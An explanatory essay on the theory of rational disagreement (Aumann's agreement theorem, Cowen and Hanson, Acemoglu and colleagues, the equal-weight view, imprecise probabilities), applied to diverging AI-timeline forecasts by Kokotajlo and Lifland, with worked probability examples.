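In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Aumann (1976) proved that two people cannot hold different probabilities for the same event if two conditions are met. First, they have a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probability if they had the same information. Second, their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

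In one of Aumann's examples, two people start with the same belief about a coin, that every possible bias is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, while the other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

To prove this, suppose that Ana's probability of 80% and Ben's of 20% are common knowledge. Consider all the situations that are still possible given their common knowledge. Ana's private information differs between these situations, but she would say 80% in every one, so the average probability across them is 80%. Ben would say 20% in every one, so the average is also 20%. They calculate this average from the same prior over the same situations, so it can't be both 80% and 20%.

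Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to guarantee that two people agree, as this version of another of Aumann's examples shows. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that it is either 1 or 4. Ana learns only whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, and Ben learns only whether it is card 4. The card is 1. Ana knows that it is 1 or 2, so she says one-half. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one-third. Each can work out the other's answer before hearing it. But Ben cannot be sure that Ana knows his answer, because she would not know it if the card were 3.

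Ana and Ben reach the same answer once they tell each other their estimates. Ben's answer of one-third tells Ana that the card is not 4. If she had narrowed the card to 3 or 4, she would now know it was 3 and drop to zero. She stays at one-half, so Ben learns that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to one-half as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland come about as close as people can to common knowledge of each other's forecasts. They work together, publish their probabilities and have discussed their differences in public. If they also had a common prior and reasoned perfectly, their forecasts should not have been two years apart in April 2026.

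### Is lasting disagreement a sign of bias?

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) show that most of Aumann's assumptions can be relaxed. People don't have to be perfect reasoners. They also don't have to be certain that they have understood each other, because a small chance of misunderstanding justifies only a small difference in their estimates. The exception is the assumption of a common prior, because people who start from different priors can disagree forever.

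The theory also implies that if Mary uses everything she learns from John's opinions, she should not be able to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. For much of 2026, though, anyone following the AI Futures Project could have predicted that Lifland's next date for an Automated Coder would be later than Kokotajlo's.

Cowen and Hanson argue that most disagreement arises because people assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this habit in others, so Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, though they think self-deception usually keeps the people involved from noticing. They do not claim to settle which differences between priors are rational.

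This criticism applies only partly to the timelines dispute. Kokotajlo and Lifland each relied on their own record and should have given due weight to the other's, but Kokotajlo partly deferred to colleagues on the growth of coding uplift. Aumann also suggested a more respectable reason for disagreement, which is that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

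Bullock, who studied how political partisans respond to new information, goes further and argues that their disagreement is never clear evidence of bias. On this argument, even people who follow the rules of probability perfectly do not have to agree more as they learn. If this is right, Kokotajlo and Lifland's failure to converge does not show that either reasoned badly.

### When evidence brings people together

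Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth some chance, however small, will eventually learn it from enough informative data (described in Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016, *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*). Two people who see the same data should then end up agreeing, even if they started with different priors.

Suppose Ana gives short timelines an 80% chance and Ben gives them 20%. They then see several independent observations, each three times as likely if timelines are short as if they are long. Each observation multiplies a person's odds by this likelihood ratio of three, so the first raises Ana's odds from 4 to 12 and Ben's from 0.25 to 0.75.

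| What Ana and Ben have seen | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| One observation | 92% | 43% | 49 points |
| Two observations | 97% | 69% | 28 points |
| Four observations | 99.7% | 95% | 4 points |
| One observation that Ben thinks uninformative | 92% | 20% | 72 points |

In the first four rows, Ana's odds stay 16 times Ben's, and they would stay so after any number of observations on which the two agree. Their probabilities converge only because the evidence keeps favouring short timelines. If the next observation favoured long timelines just as strongly, it would cancel one of the earlier ones and widen the gap between their probabilities again.

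In the last row, the same observation makes Ana and Ben disagree more because they interpret it differently, although neither has broken any rule of probability. METR's report on Anthropic allowed this kind of disagreement because readers could explain the faster progress in more than one way.

More data may not resolve the disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben count how often new AI results beat the older trend, and the share settles at 70%. Ana thinks a share that high is nine times as likely if timelines are short than if they are long, while Ben thinks it is equally likely either way. Ana's probability of short timelines rises to 97%, and Ben's stays at 20%. With a thousand more results, they could estimate the share more precisely, but their forecasts would be no closer.

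Acemoglu and colleagues prove a stronger result. In any standard model where people are certain what the data mean, adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about that meaning can make two people almost sure they will end up disagreeing substantially. Each can also be almost sure of learning the truth, because each expects the other to fail. The form of the doubt matters. In one standard example, disagreement lasts if very surprising meanings of the data are merely unlikely, but not if their probability falls off as steeply as the tails of a bell curve.

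They illustrate this with a university president deciding on a promotion. The president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work, so three papers in it count strongly in the candidate's favour, and five count for more. If the candidate had 2,000 papers in it, the president would start to doubt the journal's standards. Forecasters can respond to benchmarks in the same way. If AI keeps scoring higher on programming tests while companies keep hiring programmers, one person may conclude that mass automation is close and another that the tests mean little.

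People in this position can still agree about the data, both past and future. But a steady curve and an accelerating one can both fit past time horizons, so people who agree about the record may still disagree about how the trend will continue.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* treats failure to converge as the normal case and concludes that theorists need to place real restrictions on what people may believe, ideally based on experiments with human subjects. But results about endless data are a poor guide to how forecasters will behave over the next few years. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when people are only slightly unsure what the data mean, their beliefs stay close together for a long time before drifting apart. Timeline forecasters are more than slightly unsure, so even this temporary agreement is not guaranteed.

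### Whether to move towards an opponent

Ana and Ben could also treat each other's opinions as evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well placed to answer a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a standard case in which two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43, and the other calculates $45. According to the "equal weight" view, both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Either may discount the other's answer for an independent reason, such as how much the other has had to drink, but not merely because it differs from their own.

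Giving equal weight means averaging probabilities rather than answers. The friends should not conclude that each share is $44, which neither calculated. Likewise, if one forecaster is fairly sure of 2028 and another is fairly sure of 2040, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with peaks at those two years and very little chance of 2034.

Other philosophers think that people can reasonably keep their opinions when a peer disagrees. Some argue that the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, so the disagreement need not reveal a mistake. Some point to private evidence that can't be fully shared, such as an engineer's feel for how well coding agents work. Defenders of the equal weight view reply that the other person has private evidence too.

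The restaurant case is easy because the friends know each other's track records. Nobody has a track record of guessing how long an Automated Coder's time horizon must be, so forecasters can't establish who is a peer on that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone with no good reason to think either side is better placed to judge should probably still respond as they would to a peer. A forecaster who can't explain why their own guess is better than a well-informed colleague's should therefore move at least part of the way towards the colleague's guess.

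Forecasters can converge and still be wrong. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, they will both say 80% and may feel reassured. Similarly, most of the AI forecasters whose records Todd checked underestimated progress on benchmarks, so an average of their forecasts would also have been too low.

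Consensus has other drawbacks. If ten forecasters all adopt the group's average, readers may mistake one pooled judgement for ten independent ones. The average also hides the source of the disagreement. Lifland could trace most of the gap between his date and Kokotajlo's to the required time horizon only because each of them had kept his own numbers. Forecasters can avoid much of this by publishing both their own estimate and the one they reach after considering other people's views.

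Disagreement may also motivate useful work. Cowen and Hanson note that scientists who are unreasonably optimistic about their own projects may work harder on them and so advance knowledge further. Many academics they asked said that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralysing self-doubt. If everyone accepted the average date, researchers would have less reason to build rival models, some of which might expose a mistake in that average.

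### Agreeing about something other than the date

Ana and Ben can agree on likelihood ratios even when their probabilities are far apart. They then know in advance how much each possible result would change each of their probabilities, and evidence that consistently points the same way will bring those probabilities closer. Two people who forecast the same date but interpret evidence differently may disagree as soon as the next result arrives.

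Forecasters could also agree on a range. DiGiovanni argues that a person should hold a set of probabilities when the evidence gives no reason to settle on one. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a forecaster may give an 80% interval from 2027 to 2050 and still have a single median of 2030. A person with a set of probabilities might have medians running from 2029 to 2034. The critic in the forum discussion similarly recommended that someone who cannot say why 2040 is a better median than 2050 keep both, though they may still have good reason to reject 2060.

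Some disagreements disappear on this approach. Cowen and Hanson cite work by the philosopher Isaac Levi in which two people with sets of probabilities count as disagreeing only if their sets do not overlap. If Ana's medians ran from 2028 to 2033 and Ben's from 2031 to 2038, neither would have grounds to call a median of 2032 unreasonable. Forecasters can easily reach such agreement by widening their sets, but a very wide set does little to help someone who has to plan.

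Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues from a series of bets that a perfectly rational person always assigns an event a single probability rather than a range. Suppose one bet wins $12 if AI automates coding by 2030 and loses $10 if it does not, and a second bet does the reverse. Someone whose probabilities run from 20% to 80% may refuse both because neither is clearly worth taking, even though taking both guarantees a $2 profit. Anyone with a single probability would take at least one. DiGiovanni replies that betting odds are not the same as beliefs, and that having to choose a number for a decision does not show that the evidence supports that number.

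People can also agree on what to do. While a doctor suspends judgement about whether surgery is better than medication, the patient goes without surgery. *The practical value of flawed models* argues similarly that someone who refuses to act on a flawed model of timelines is still acting on another one, often the unstated assumption that things will stay much as they are. Preparing for short timelines can damage a person's career or credibility if the forecast is wrong, but being unprepared for them could leave society exposed to mass unemployment or new weapons.

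Suppose a precaution uses 1 unit of resources and prevents a loss of 10 units if timelines are short. Anyone who gives short timelines more than a 10% chance should take it, so Ana at 80% and Ben at 20% both should. If it uses 4 units, only Ana should. Kokotajlo and Erdil had different estimates too, but they agreed in November 2026 that society needed a serious plan.

Agreement on the date would not settle every decision either. Two people who both expect superhuman AI by 2030 could still disagree about whether to pause development. In DiGiovanni's example, a pause might give safety researchers and governments more time, or it might mainly slow the careful developers and let more dangerous ones catch up.
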